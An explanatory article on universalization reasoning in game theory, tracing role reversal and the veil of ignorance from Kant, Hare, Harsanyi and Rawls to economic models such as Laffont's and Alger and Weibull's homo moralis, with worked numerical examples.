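# Universalization reasoning in games: choosing as if one's own role could be reversed

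## What does a player ask when she imagines the roles reversed?

In universalization reasoning, a person judges an option by what would happen if the other people involved acted in the same way. When their positions differ, as a seller's and a buyer's do, she reverses the roles and imagines herself in the other position, facing someone who follows her own plan. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and psychologists study it as part of everyday moral judgement. Economists have built it into game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people do. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, lists work that applies it to bargaining, taxation, voting and vaccination. In standard game theory, by contrast, each person takes the behaviour of the others as fixed and picks whatever best serves her own goals.

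### A defective good

A single small decision can distinguish the two ways of thinking. A seller has 150 points and a buyer has 100. The seller owns a good with a defect, so the buyer would enjoy owning it less than the seller does. If the seller keeps it, both keep the points they have. If she sells it, she ends with 165 points and the buyer with 90. The buyer has already agreed to the price and has no further say. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, devised this decision for a laboratory experiment.

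In game theory terms, the seller and the buyer are the players, and selling and keeping are the seller's two actions. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. It can measure money, winning or feeling guilty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Here it is the number of points a player ends up with. When the outcome is uncertain, a player's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A fair coin toss between 150 and 100 points has an expected payoff of 125.

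A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, taking the other players' choices as fixed. The seller's best response is to sell, since 165 is more than 150. The buyer's ten-point loss does not affect her best response unless she cares about him, in which case the payoffs should already have included that concern.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each choice is a best response to the others. Only one person chooses in the sale, so two standard examples show this better. In the first, two hunters can catch a deer together, worth 2 to each of them, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 1. A hunter who goes after the deer alone gets nothing. Both hunting deer is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, because a hunter who switched alone would do worse. In the second, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each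 and two who defect get 1 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would get more if both cooperated.

These two games are symmetric because both players have the same actions, and an action's payoff depends only on what the other player does, not on who chooses it. Swapping the two hunters, for example, changes nothing. The sale is asymmetric because one player starts richer and makes the decision while the poorer player waits.

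### Four questions the seller could ask

The best-response question is *Which action gives me the highest payoff, given what the other player does?* A player can ask it in any game, symmetric or not, and the seller who asks it sells. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) phrases it as "What if I alone change my action?", where "alone" means that the other player's action stays fixed.

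In the plainest form of universalization, a player asks, "What if everyone did this?" *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) gives the everyday wording as "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?", which a parent might say to a child who has picked a flower in the park. In a symmetric game the question has a clear meaning and often a quick answer. If both prisoners cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1, so a player who asks it cooperates. In the deer hunt, she hunts deer, because everyone hunting deer is better than everyone hunting hare. She doesn't have to guess what her partner will do, as she would to find a best response.

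Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) state explicitly in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* that this is a thought experiment. A player who reasons this way uses the imagined case to rank her options. She does not expect her choice to lead anyone else to choose the same way, and she may even know that the other player is about to defect.

In the sale, the seller cannot simply ask what would happen if everyone did what she does, because the buyer has nothing to sell. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, observes that anyone who universalizes among unequal players first has to define what it means for them to behave alike. If she asks what would happen if every *seller* did this, but assumes she will always be a seller, she has no reason to hold back. Other sellers would pass on their defective goods to other buyers, and she would still have her 165.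 To see any effect on her own payoff, she has to imagine being the buyer.

For a seller, the role-reversal question is "What if I were the buyer, and the seller followed my plan?" *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) analyses a trading game in which a seller considers what she would earn as a buyer who met a seller using her own strategy, and a buyer does the same in the other direction. Her strategy must therefore be a plan for both roles, which in this game means one price to ask when selling and one highest price to accept when buying. In the sale of the defective good, the plan includes no action for the buyer, so it is just "sell if I am the seller" or "keep the good if I am the seller".

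A seller who considered only the buyer's side would never sell, because the buyer is better off with 100 than with 90. She would refuse even if she stood to gain a thousand points and he would lose only one. This is too strict a test of whether she would accept a plan in both positions, because in one of them she is the person who gains. A player who fully reverses the roles gives equal weight to what she gains from the plan as the seller and what she would lose from it as the buyer. She can also reverse them partially, giving the imagined case some weight and her actual situation the rest, and economists have a formal rule for that.

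A player might ask, *What would I choose if I did not know which of the two I would be?* This question puts her behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. For some purposes it is the same as imagining the roles reversed, but the two differ in an important way once the number of people on each side matters.

The best-response question can be asked in any game, and universalization suits symmetric ones. Role reversal and the veil of ignorance add something distinct only when the players have different roles. If the two positions are exactly alike, being in the other player's place while she follows my plan is the same as both of us following it, so the role-reversal question becomes "what if everyone did this?". The veil of ignorance also adds nothing in that case, because I lose no relevant information by not knowing which of two identical hunters I will be.

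Roles can still be useful, because they let two people follow the same plan and do different things. Suppose two people reach a door too narrow for both. Going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1, and if both push or both wait, neither gets anything. If they must follow the same plan and it can't depend on roles, the best they can do is for each to toss a coin. They clash half the time, and each can expect 0.75. Now suppose one arrives from the left and the other from the right, with equal chances of each. If both follow the plan "go first from the left, wait on the right", they never clash, and each can expect 1.5. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) has an example with these payoffs, but it doesn't involve a door.

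### When the buyer loses more than the seller gains

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe varied the payoffs of the sale. In another version, which contrasts sharply with the first, the seller has 200 points and the buyer has 190. If she sells, she gains 10 points, ending with 210, and he loses 90, ending with 100.

A player who looks for her best response compares 210 with 200 and sells, just as she did when the comparison was 165 with 150. The buyer's loss has grown from 10 points to 90, but even a loss of 190 wouldn't change her choice, because she compares only her own two outcomes in the role she actually has.

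A player who fully reverses the roles instead asks whether the seller gains at least as much as the buyer loses. In the first version, under the plan "sell if I am the seller", she would gain 15 points as the seller and lose 10 as the buyer, so she sells. In the second, she would gain 10 and lose 90, so she keeps the good. The sale leaves the buyer worse off in both versions, yet she is willing to make it in the first. Role reversal permits this harm when she would accept the risk of suffering it herself for an equal chance at the gain.

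Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, makes the words "equal chance" literal by adding a first step that assigns the roles at random, which turns any unequal game into a symmetric one. In this symmetrized game, a coin toss determines who sells, and each player decides in advance what she would do as the seller. Both players now have the same options and prospects, and each one's expected payoff is the average of her payoffs in the two roles. If both plan to sell in the first version, for instance, each gets 165 as the seller and 90 as the buyer, which averages 127.5.

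| Plans for the seller's role | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both players would sell | 127.5 | 155 |
| She would sell, the other would keep | 132.5 | 200 |
| She would keep, the other would sell | 120 | 150 |
| Both players would keep | 125 | 195 |

First suppose she takes the other player's plan as fixed. Selling then raises her average payoff, whatever that plan is, by 7.5 points in the first version and 5 in the second. These are half of 15 and half of 10, since she is the seller half the time. So a player who knows nothing about her role and cares only about her own payoff still sells in both versions. Rivero-Wildemauwe explains that in the trading game, a player's choice as the seller interacts only with the other player's choice as the buyer, so she can work out each role separately, as if there were no veil. Laslier finds that "the veil of ignorance has simply no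 effect" even when players care about each other's payoffs.

The veil differs from role reversal because not knowing her role gives the player a chance of being the buyer, but the other player would then decide whether to sell, and her own restraint as a seller would not prevent the sale. Her answer changes only when she supposes that the other player has the same plan as she does. This rules out the two middle rows of the table. Selling is then better in the first version, by 127.5 to 125, and keeping is better in the second, by 195 to 155. The veil question can also include this supposition, if she has to choose a single rule for whoever turns out to be the seller. The two questions then agree, and much confusion comes from not saying which veil is meant.

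The second column has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by selling while the other keeps, and worst by keeping while the other sells. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to sell, which leaves each with 40 points less than if both had kept. The dilemma was hard to see in the original decision, where one person chose and the other had to accept the result. The first column has no such conflict, because selling is each player's best response and both also do better with a shared plan to sell than with one to keep, though only by 2.5 points.

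All these sums require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's, which best response does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that payoff numbers express one player's own evaluations, and that standard game theory makes no comparisons between players. Multiplying all of the buyer's numbers by ten, so that the first version takes him from 1,000 to 900, doesn't change the seller's best response. But a player who reverses the roles would now weigh a gain of 15 against a loss of 100 and refuse to sell. She needs a common scale for the two positions. Points that both players can exchange for the same money provide one, at least roughly. Even then, the averages treat a point as worth the same to someone who has 165 as to someone who has 90. A cautious player might well give up those two and a half points to avoid the chance of ending with 90, and so keep the good in both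 versions.

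## What does the idea owe to Kant and to Rawls?

Economists who ask "what if everyone did this?" usually trace the question to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, and many call their own rules Kantian. The veil of ignorance came later, from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both thought that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing their own positions, but they disagreed about which rules those would be. After Harsanyi's papers but before Rawls's book, the British philosopher R. M. Hare turned role reversal into a formal argument.

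### Kant's test of a maxim

Kant proposed a test for maxims in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it usually includes her situation and purpose as well as the action. She may act on it only if she can at the same time will that it become a universal law, so that everyone in her situation acts on it too.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and can get a loan only by promising to repay it by a certain date, which he knows he can't do. His maxim is to borrow whenever he is short of money and falsely promise to repay. If everyone in need did this, lenders would laugh at such promises and refuse to lend. Kant writes, "I can will the lie but not at all a universal law to lie." The man's promise works only if lenders believe it, so he can't act on his maxim and also will that everyone act on it.

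The man might also decide to be honest because a lie could make people trust him less later. This is how game theorists explain much of the cooperation among people who will meet again. Kant grants that this is often good advice, but he thinks it has nothing to do with duty, because a man who was honest for that reason would lie whenever lying was safe. He also says that a maxim fails the test because it could not be a law for everyone, not because of any disadvantage to the liar or to anyone else.

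A maxim can also fail in a weaker way. Kant describes a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides to leave them alone. Kant admits that humanity could survive well enough if everyone did the same. But he argues that nobody could will such a law, because the man may one day need help himself and the law would leave him no hope of getting it. This is the closest Kant comes to role reversal. Unlike an economist, he does not consider how likely the man is to need help, or how much the man would give up by helping others in the meantime.

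Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) sets out the main readings and turns one of them into a system of formal logic. On the logical reading, the false promise fails because there would be no such thing as promising in a world where everyone in need lied. Murder is a problem for this reading, since killing doesn't depend on any convention and would remain possible however common it became. On the teleological reading, rational beings have natural purposes, such as happiness, and a universal law must not conflict with them. On the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, the action must still achieve its purpose when everyone with that purpose does the same. A false promise would no longer bring in any money. Killing someone for money would fail too, because others would kill the killer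 for the money.

Olson uses the practical reading, and it gives an odd result for the sale of the defective good. In an ordinary market, buyers would become suspicious if every seller passed on defective goods, so the seller's plan would defeat itself much as the false promise does. But in the laboratory, the buyer has already agreed and cannot back out, so the plan would work just as well if every seller followed it, whether the buyer loses 10 points or 90. The sizes of the gain and the loss make no difference on the practical reading of Kant, although they do matter in full role reversal.

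Kant could still object to the sale on other grounds. He also formulates his principle as a demand to treat humanity as an end, never merely as a means. He uses this version to condemn the false promise again, since the lender could not agree to what the borrower is really doing. One of Kant's English translators points out that in his later system of ethical duties, only the duty to help others relies on the idea of universal law. Kant derives the other fifteen from the demand to treat humanity as an end. Economists have therefore taken up a part of his ethics that he used less than this demand.

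Universalization reasoning in games draws on an idea closely related to Kant's account of wrongdoing. Kant observes that when people break a duty, they don't want everyone to do the same; they want the rule to stay in force with an exception for themselves. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it profits only because other people keep their promises. A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma likewise profits only if the other player cooperates, and once she universalizes, she stops considering the outcome in which she alone defects.

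### The Golden Rule

Kant rejects the comparison between his principle and the Golden Rule in a footnote. He means the negative form of the rule, which tells people not to do to others what they don't want done to themselves. He calls it trivial and says it can't be a universal law, because it includes no duties to oneself and doesn't establish a duty to help others. Many people would happily go without help if that excused them from giving any. A criminal could also use the rule to argue against his punishment, since the judge would not want to go to prison himself.

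The criminal's argument works only if the judge considers nothing but the criminal's side. A judge who gave weight to every position, including those of the people the punishment protects, could answer it.

The objection about helping is more serious for role reversal, because a player who reverses the roles starts from what she wants in each position. If she would prefer a world in which nobody helped anybody, she has no reason to help. But Kant has a similar problem, since his argument for helping relies on the prosperous man wanting help someday, and he admits in the footnote that some people would do without it. His defenders can reply that what a person *can will* is different from what she wants, a difference Olson stresses. The translator's notes to the *Groundwork* suggest how it applies here. Every rational being pursues its own happiness and must therefore will the help of others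 as a means to it, whether or not it likes having to help in return. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether someone can rationally accept a small risk of going without help, and an economist would say that people accept such risks all the time.

### Hare's creditor

Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963) contains a version of the Golden Rule that depends on the meaning of the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his main example. One man owes money to a second, who owes money to a third, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. The second man can say "I will put my debtor in prison" without difficulty. But if he says "I ought to", Hare thinks he must make the same judgement about every similar case and be willing for people to act on it. He would then have to accept that his own creditor should put him in prison. He doesn't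 want that, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison his debtor.

The third man only makes the example more vivid, because a creditor with no debts of his own must still accept the judgement for the imagined case in which he is the debtor. Someone could try to evade this by describing his own situation in such detail that the rule he proposes would never apply to anyone else, for instance by adding that it covers only left-handed debtors from one small town. Olson leaves circumstances out of the formal definition of a maxim partly because people could tailor them to get the verdict they wanted. But the evasion fails against Hare's argument because, as Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) explains in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, the creditor must imagine himself with the debtor's characteristics, including being left-handed and coming from that town.

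A universal rule can be very specific. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer cases than "always tell the truth", but Hare counts both as universal because neither names anyone. By the same standard, "sell if you are the seller" is a universal rule even though the buyer can't act on it.

A creditor can escape the argument in two ways. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that the creditor can stop making moral judgements and send his debtor to prison without contradicting himself. He can also be what Hare calls a fanatic, someone so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he would accept it for himself. Hare allowed this second escape in 1963, but by *Moral Thinking* (1981) he was treating the fanatic's ideal as one preference among many, to be weighed against all the others by its strength. This change made him a kind of utilitarian, since he now held that people should maximize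 the total satisfaction of preferences, and it brought him close to full role reversal. A creditor who reasons this way may still send the debtor to prison if he needs the money badly enough and the debtor has little to fear from a short stay.

Suppose the creditor would find a month alone in a cell restful, while the debtor is terrified of it. The creditor has no objection to prison if he imagines being there with his own tastes, but he does if he imagines having the debtor's tastes too. Hare requires him to imagine having the debtor's tastes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare built this requirement into the meaning of "I", so that supposing I am someone else already involves giving weight to what that person wants.

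Deciding which of the other person's wants should count is harder. A neighbor may want me to change my diet, though he will never see me eat. An Egyptian king may have wanted a grand funeral that he would not live to enjoy. Hare left the matter as "unfinished business" in 1981. Game theory avoids the difficulty by taking the payoffs as given. When the seller imagines being the buyer, she adopts his payoffs, so the 90 points are worth as much to her as to him. Anyone who applies the reasoning outside a laboratory has to decide which wants the payoffs should include.

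### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi approached the problem through the theory of risk. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that she always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. In a two-page note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) applied this theory to moral judgement. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, identify its brief argument as the first sketch of what economists now call the Impartial Observer Theorem.

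Harsanyi imagines someone choosing between ways of organizing a society. Heath (1988) describes two conditions on her choice. She has an equal chance of taking the place of any member, and she must judge each place by the feelings and attitudes of the person who occupies it. Harsanyi thus gives the same answer as Hare about whose tastes to use. If there are *n* people and person *i* gets utility *uᵢ* under some arrangement, the observer's expected utility is

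(*u₁* + *u₂* + … + *uₙ*) / *n*

She prefers the arrangement that makes this average highest. If the number of people is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest total, so a utilitarian would choose it too.

Two years later Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, reached a similar formula without the imagined lottery. Suppose that every person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, that the social ranking does too, and that two prospects are equally good socially whenever they are equally good for every person. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The argument doesn't establish the weights. Harsanyi thought that whether they rest on facts or on value judgements depends on how much one knows about the people concerned. Assuming an equal chance of being anyone determines the weights by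 making them equal.

If points measure utility, an observer with an equal chance of being either player prefers a rule of selling in the first version of the sale, because it averages 127.5 against 125 for keeping. But suppose people are cautious, in the sense that each extra point matters less to them the more they have. If their utility is the square root of their points, selling still has the higher average, 11.17 to 11.12. If it is the logarithm, which makes them more cautious, the observer can compare the two options by multiplying the players' final points. Selling gives 165 × 90 = 14,850 and keeping gives 150 × 100 = 15,000, so she prefers keeping. Harsanyi's method therefore doesn't always favor the option with more total points.

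Critics have asked whether utilities of this kind also measure how well people's lives go. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from choices among gambles, and someone who hates risk may benefit as much from additional good fortune as someone who enjoys risk. If these utilities don't measure well-being, the observer who maximizes their average is not maximizing average well-being, and Harsanyi's argument supports utilitarianism less than he thought.

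### Rawls and the worst position

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) also has people choose behind a veil, but they must agree together on the basic rules of their society. None of them knows her class, talents, religion, aims in life or attitude to risk. Since nothing sets these people apart, an argument that convinces one of them will convince them all, and nobody can press for rules that favor her own position.

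In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) attributes the difference between Harsanyi and Rawls to Harsanyi's assumption that rational people maximize expected utility. Doing so requires probabilities, and Rawls denies that the people behind his veil have any. Not knowing which position one will have is different from knowing that every position is equally likely. People choosing the rules of their society have no evidence that their chances are equal. A player may well have such evidence in an experiment, or in a game that begins by assigning the roles at random, because she knows, for example, that a fair coin will decide who sells and who buys.

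Rawls also thinks the parties behind the veil of ignorance would be foolish to gamble. Their choice settles their prospects for life and they can't take it back. If they can secure a decent minimum by choosing cautiously, they have little use for more, while some other principles might allow slavery or serfdom. They must also make the agreement in good faith, and he doubts that someone who gambled and ended up at the bottom could go on supporting rules that kept her there for the benefit of others.

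Rawls also objects to how Harsanyi's observer handles differences in taste. An expected utility is supposed to express one person's aims, but the observer judges the rich person's place by the rich person's aims and the poor person's place by the poor person's, then averages the results. Rawls thinks this average doesn't represent anyone's prospects, since no single person has all the aims that went into it. The same objection applies to Hare's creditor once he takes on the debtor's tastes and weighs them against his own.

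Rawls concludes that people behind the veil would choose as if following the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. After securing equal liberties and fair opportunities for everyone, they would accept only those inequalities that benefited the worst off. The table applies both ways of thinking to the sale and treats points as utility. In the last row, the seller starts with 100 points and the buyer with 150, and a sale again gives her 15 points and takes 10 from him.

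| Version of the sale | Average if she keeps | Average if she sells | Worst position if she keeps | Worst position if she sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 125 | 127.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Second version | 195 | 155 | 190 | 100 |
| First version, poorer seller | 125 | 127.5 | 100 | 115 |

The two observers disagree only in the first version. The one who compares averages sells, and the one who looks to the worst position refuses, because selling leaves someone with 90 instead of 100. In the second version, both refuse because the buyer loses far more than the seller gains. When the seller is poorer than the buyer, both sell, even though the buyer still loses 10 points. Looking to the worst position is therefore different from siding with the buyer.

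The rule can still be very strict, since no gain to a richer seller could make up for even a one-point loss to the buyer. Harsanyi made a similar criticism in 1975. He argued that someone who judged every choice by its worst possible outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. His criticism seems right for ordinary decisions.

But Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property system and taxes. In 1974 he wrote that it was not meant for small-scale questions like how a doctor should treat patients. Applying his theory to defective goods would mean comparing sales laws by the lives that people with the worst prospects could expect under each. Those people might do better under a law that allowed some bad bargains, if it also kept goods cheap. Refusing the first sale because it would leave one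 buyer with 90 points applies Rawls's principle to the kind of small-scale decision he excluded.

Rawls considered the veil of ignorance a way of making Kant's ethics more precise. Kant held that people are free when they act on principles they could give themselves simply as rational beings, whatever their particular desires. Behind the veil, people don't know their particular desires, so they can't choose principles to suit them. They know only that they want things useful for almost any purpose, such as liberty and income. For Rawls, acting on the principles they would choose is a way of being free in Kant's sense.

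Kant's borrower, however, knows who he is and has a maxim to test. Some philosophers object that the veil requires stronger impartiality than Kant did, and that this explains why many who use it give no priority to the worse off. Michael Moehler defends the veil in an article summarized in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016). He argues that its impartiality is not essentially different from Kant's, and that some theories that use it give no priority to the worse off because of how they combine impartiality with other moral ideals. The disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls supports his second claim. Both use a veil, but they reach different results because they make different assumptions about probability and risk.

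### How Kantian are the economists?

The French economist Jean-Jacques Laffont used the label "Kantian economics" for a model he published in 1975. In it, identical people decide how much to pay toward something they will all enjoy regardless of who pays. Each assumes that everyone else will contribute the same amount as she does, so together they provide the efficient amount without any tax. Grillo, who credits Laffont with starting the discussion in economics, doubts that the name fits. People in these models choose the action that would have the best consequences if everyone took it. Grillo considers this closer to rule-consequentialism, the view that an action is right if it follows from rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences.

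The prisoner's dilemma supports Grillo's doubt. In an economist's model, a universalizing player cooperates because she gets 2 points if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Her reasons for wanting points don't matter there, but they matter a great deal on the practical reading of Kant. If her maxim is to defect in order to get 3, it fails, because she gets only 1 when everyone defects. If her purpose is to avoid ending up with nothing, defecting still achieves it when everyone defects. That maxim therefore passes the universalization test, which is the part of Kant's theory that economists claim to use, though Kant might condemn it for some other reason.

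Laslier makes a better case for the name. Following the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, he points out that Kant tested maxims rather than single actions, and that a maxim leads to different actions in different circumstances. Similarly, a plan for both roles can prescribe a different action in each. This similarity explains how a buyer and a seller can follow one principle. Laslier and Grillo can both be right, because Laslier's argument concerns what people universalize, while Grillo's objection concerns how they judge the result.

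Harsanyi distinguished between act and rule utilitarianism. An act utilitarian chooses the action that produces the most total welfare in her situation. A rule utilitarian acts on the general rule that would produce the most total welfare if people followed it. In the deer hunt, an act utilitarian who expects her partner to go after a hare also goes after one, because two hares are worth 2 in total and a failed attempt at a deer would leave them with 1. A rule utilitarian hunts deer because the best rule for both hunters gives them 4 in total, and a player who universalizes also hunts deer.

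But Harsanyi thought of the rule as a moral code that a society adopts together. Laslier notes that Harsanyi never specified how this would happen, and that players in these models each choose a plan on their own. When they choose behind the veil out of concern for one another's payoffs, Laslier would rather call the result a mild form of act utilitarianism.

Players in some of these models also give the universalized case only part of the weight and give the rest to their actual situation. No reading of Kant allows this. He describes people who accept a principle as binding on everyone but allow themselves a few exceptions that seem small or unavoidable, as if reason could compromise with inclination. He thought this was very common and that nobody who judged impartially could justify it. Economists who want to predict what people do have good reason to include the compromise, whether or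 not Kant would have accepted the label "Kantian" for it.

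## How is the reasoning written down as a rule of choice?

*The Impacts of Other-Regarding Preferences and Ethical Choice on Environmental Outcomes* (Long, 2016) recounts how Laffont introduced his 1975 model. He asked why people at the beach in some countries carry their empty beer cans to a bin a few hundred meters away, although one more can in the sand would hardly affect their own day. His explanation was that people act according to some ethics, and that these people follow Kant's rule. He thought the hope that others would see them and do the same was a weak explanation among strangers.

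In Laffont's model, each person contributes what she would want everyone to contribute. To keep the argument simple, he assumed that people are identical. He knew that "the same action" would usually have to mean "the same kind of action", and that its exact meaning would depend on the model.

Suppose two people own identical cottages on a beach, and each decides how many hours to spend clearing it. If one of them works *x* hours and her neighbor works *y*, her payoff is

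12(*x* + *y*) − (*x* + *y*)²/2 − *x*²

The first two terms are her benefit from a cleaner beach, which grows more slowly as total hours increase. The last term is the burden of her own effort. If she takes her neighbor's hours as fixed, her best response is to work (12 − *y*)/3 hours. In the only Nash equilibrium, both work three hours and each gets 45.

If she reasons like the people Laffont describes, she assumes her neighbor works exactly as long as she does. Her payoff becomes 24*x* − 3*x*², which is highest at four hours. If both reason this way, each gets 48, and no other choice of hours would give the two a higher total.

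She reaches the efficient amount without thinking about her neighbor's benefit. When she looks for a best response, she ignores the good that her extra hour does him, so she works too little. If she universalizes instead, she assumes that he matches each extra hour she works, and she counts what his hour does for her. Because the two owners are identical, his hour benefits her exactly as much as hers benefits him. Grillo points out that identical positions also guarantee that both arrive at the same contribution and benefit equally from it. If she enjoyed a clean beach twice as much as he did, she would want both to work 4.8 hours and he would want both to work 4, so they would contribute different amounts even though both universalized.

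Laffont's rule also does not depend on what the neighbor actually does. If he chooses his best response to her four hours, he works two hours and forty minutes and gets about 51, while she gets about 42. Under the rule, she would work four hours even if she knew this in advance. Few people are that indifferent to how others behave, so a rule meant to describe them needs to combine universalization with responding to what others do.

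### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull combine them in a weighted average. They arrived at the formula by asking which goals evolution would favor, but it can be understood without that argument. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the payoff a player gets from choosing *x* when the other player chooses *y*. In a symmetric game, a player whom they call homo moralis chooses *x* to maximize

(1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*)

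The first term is her payoff against the other player's actual choice. The second is the payoff she would get if he made the same choice as her. The number κ, her degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the second term counts. Both terms contain only her own payoff. I call the whole expression her utility, to distinguish it from the payoffs in it.

At κ = 0 the second term disappears and she chooses her best response, as in standard game theory. At κ = 1 the first term disappears and she chooses as Laffont's people do, whatever the other player does. Alger and Weibull call the first player homo oeconomicus and the second homo kantiensis.

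A player with κ between 0 and 1 still responds to what the other player does, but less than homo oeconomicus does. If the neighbor works four hours on the beach, homo oeconomicus works about 2.7 hours, a player with κ = ½ works about 3.6, and homo kantiensis works four. Alger and Weibull show that, for shared goods of this kind, when both owners have the same κ, each works until the cost of a little more effort equals 1 + κ times her own benefit from it. With these payoffs, each owner works 6(1 + κ)/(2 + κ) hours, which rises from three to four as κ goes from 0 to 1.

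With more than two players, partial universalization can take more than one form. Laslier describes κ as the fraction of the other players who would choose the same action. Long has proposed that each player has a set of "virtual co-movers" and behaves as if they would act as she does. Unlike κ, which gives only the weight she puts on that thought, the set identifies which players she has in mind. A player who looks for her best response includes only herself, and a fully Kantian player includes everyone. Someone in between might include the other cottages on her stretch of beach but not those across the bay.

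### Two thresholds in a prisoner's dilemma

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but let a player who defects against a cooperator get 2.5 instead of 3, as Laslier does. The other payoffs are still 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The formula gives homo moralis these utilities:

| Her action | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
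| Cooperate | 2 | 2κ |
| Defect | 2.5 − 1.5κ | 1 |

If the other player cooperates and she does too, her actual and universalized payoffs are both 2, so their weighted average is 2 for any κ. If she defects instead, she actually gets 2.5 but would get 1 if both defected, so the weighted average is 2.5(1 − κ) + κ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when κ is 1/3 or more.

Against a defector, cooperating gives her an actual payoff of 0 and a universalized payoff of 2, so she values it at 2κ. Both payoffs from defecting are 1, so she values it at 1. She therefore cooperates only if κ is at least 1/2.

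When both players have a κ below 1/3, they defect, and when both are above 1/2, they cooperate. Between these thresholds, each wants to do what the other does. At κ = 0.4, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.9, while if the other defects, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1. Both cooperating and both defecting are therefore Nash equilibria. Like the two deer hunters, each player has to trust that the other will cooperate, and two players who expect each other to defect will both defect.

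The thresholds differ because defecting gains a player only half a point against a cooperator but a full point against a defector, and it takes more morality to give up the larger gain. With the earlier temptation payoff of 3, defecting gains a full point either way, so both thresholds are 1/2 and the middle range disappears.

Letting players randomize changes nothing in this game, but it matters in other dilemmas. In an ordinary best response, randomizing between two actions gives a player an average of their payoffs, which can't beat the better of the two. But when she universalizes, she imagines both players randomizing, and sometimes one will cooperate while the other defects. In an example from Alger and Weibull, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Players with κ = ½ settle on cooperating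 two-thirds of the time. If her opponent does this, a player values doing the same at about 4.56, always cooperating at 4.5, and always defecting at about 4.33.

Randomizing helps there because the two players get 9 points in total when one cooperates and the other defects, while the totals for mutual cooperation and mutual defection average 8. In Laslier's version, the corresponding figures are 2.5 and 3, so the players do better by making the same choice.

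### A plan for both roles

The term π(*x*, *x*) has no meaning when the players have different actions. Grillo notes that Alger and Weibull have no separate formula for such games. They apply the same formula to the symmetrized game, where a fair coin assigns the roles. They credit this approach to Reinhard Selten, who used it in 1980 to study the evolution of behavior in games. Rivero-Wildemauwe lays out the steps for applying it to any game with two roles.

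Call what a player plans to do as the seller *s* and what she plans to do as the buyer *b*. Let *S*(*s*, *b*) be the seller's payoff and *B*(*s*, *b*) the buyer's when the seller does *s* and the buyer does *b*. If the other player's plan is *s′* and *b′*, her average payoff is

½ *S*(*s*, *b′*) + ½ *B*(*s′*, *b*)

Her selling plan meets his buying plan half the time, and her buying plan meets his selling plan the other half. To universalize, she replaces his plan with her own:

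½ *S*(*s*, *b*) + ½ *B*(*s*, *b*)

She now imagines her own selling plan meeting her own buying plan, with an equal chance of being on either side. Homo moralis weights the first average by 1 − κ and the second by κ.

Suppose the owner of an object values it at 20 and the buyer values it at 50. A player who wants a good deal in either role might plan to ask for 45 as the seller and to pay no more than 30 as the buyer. Either offer could succeed with some partners, but if both players followed this plan, they would never trade, and the universalized payoff would be zero. If she instead plans to ask for 35 as the seller and pay up to 35 as the buyer, the trade happens and her universalized payoff is 15. It would also be 15 if both numbers were 25 or 48, because whatever she paid as the buyer she would receive as the seller. Universalizing the plan therefore gives her a reason to make the trade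 possible but no reason to prefer one price over another.

A plan for both roles can matter even in symmetric games. Suppose a coin toss labels the two prisoners Left and Right, and they may act on the labels. A player can now choose to cooperate as Left and defect as Right. If both followed that plan, Right would always exploit Left, and each player would average half the temptation payoff.

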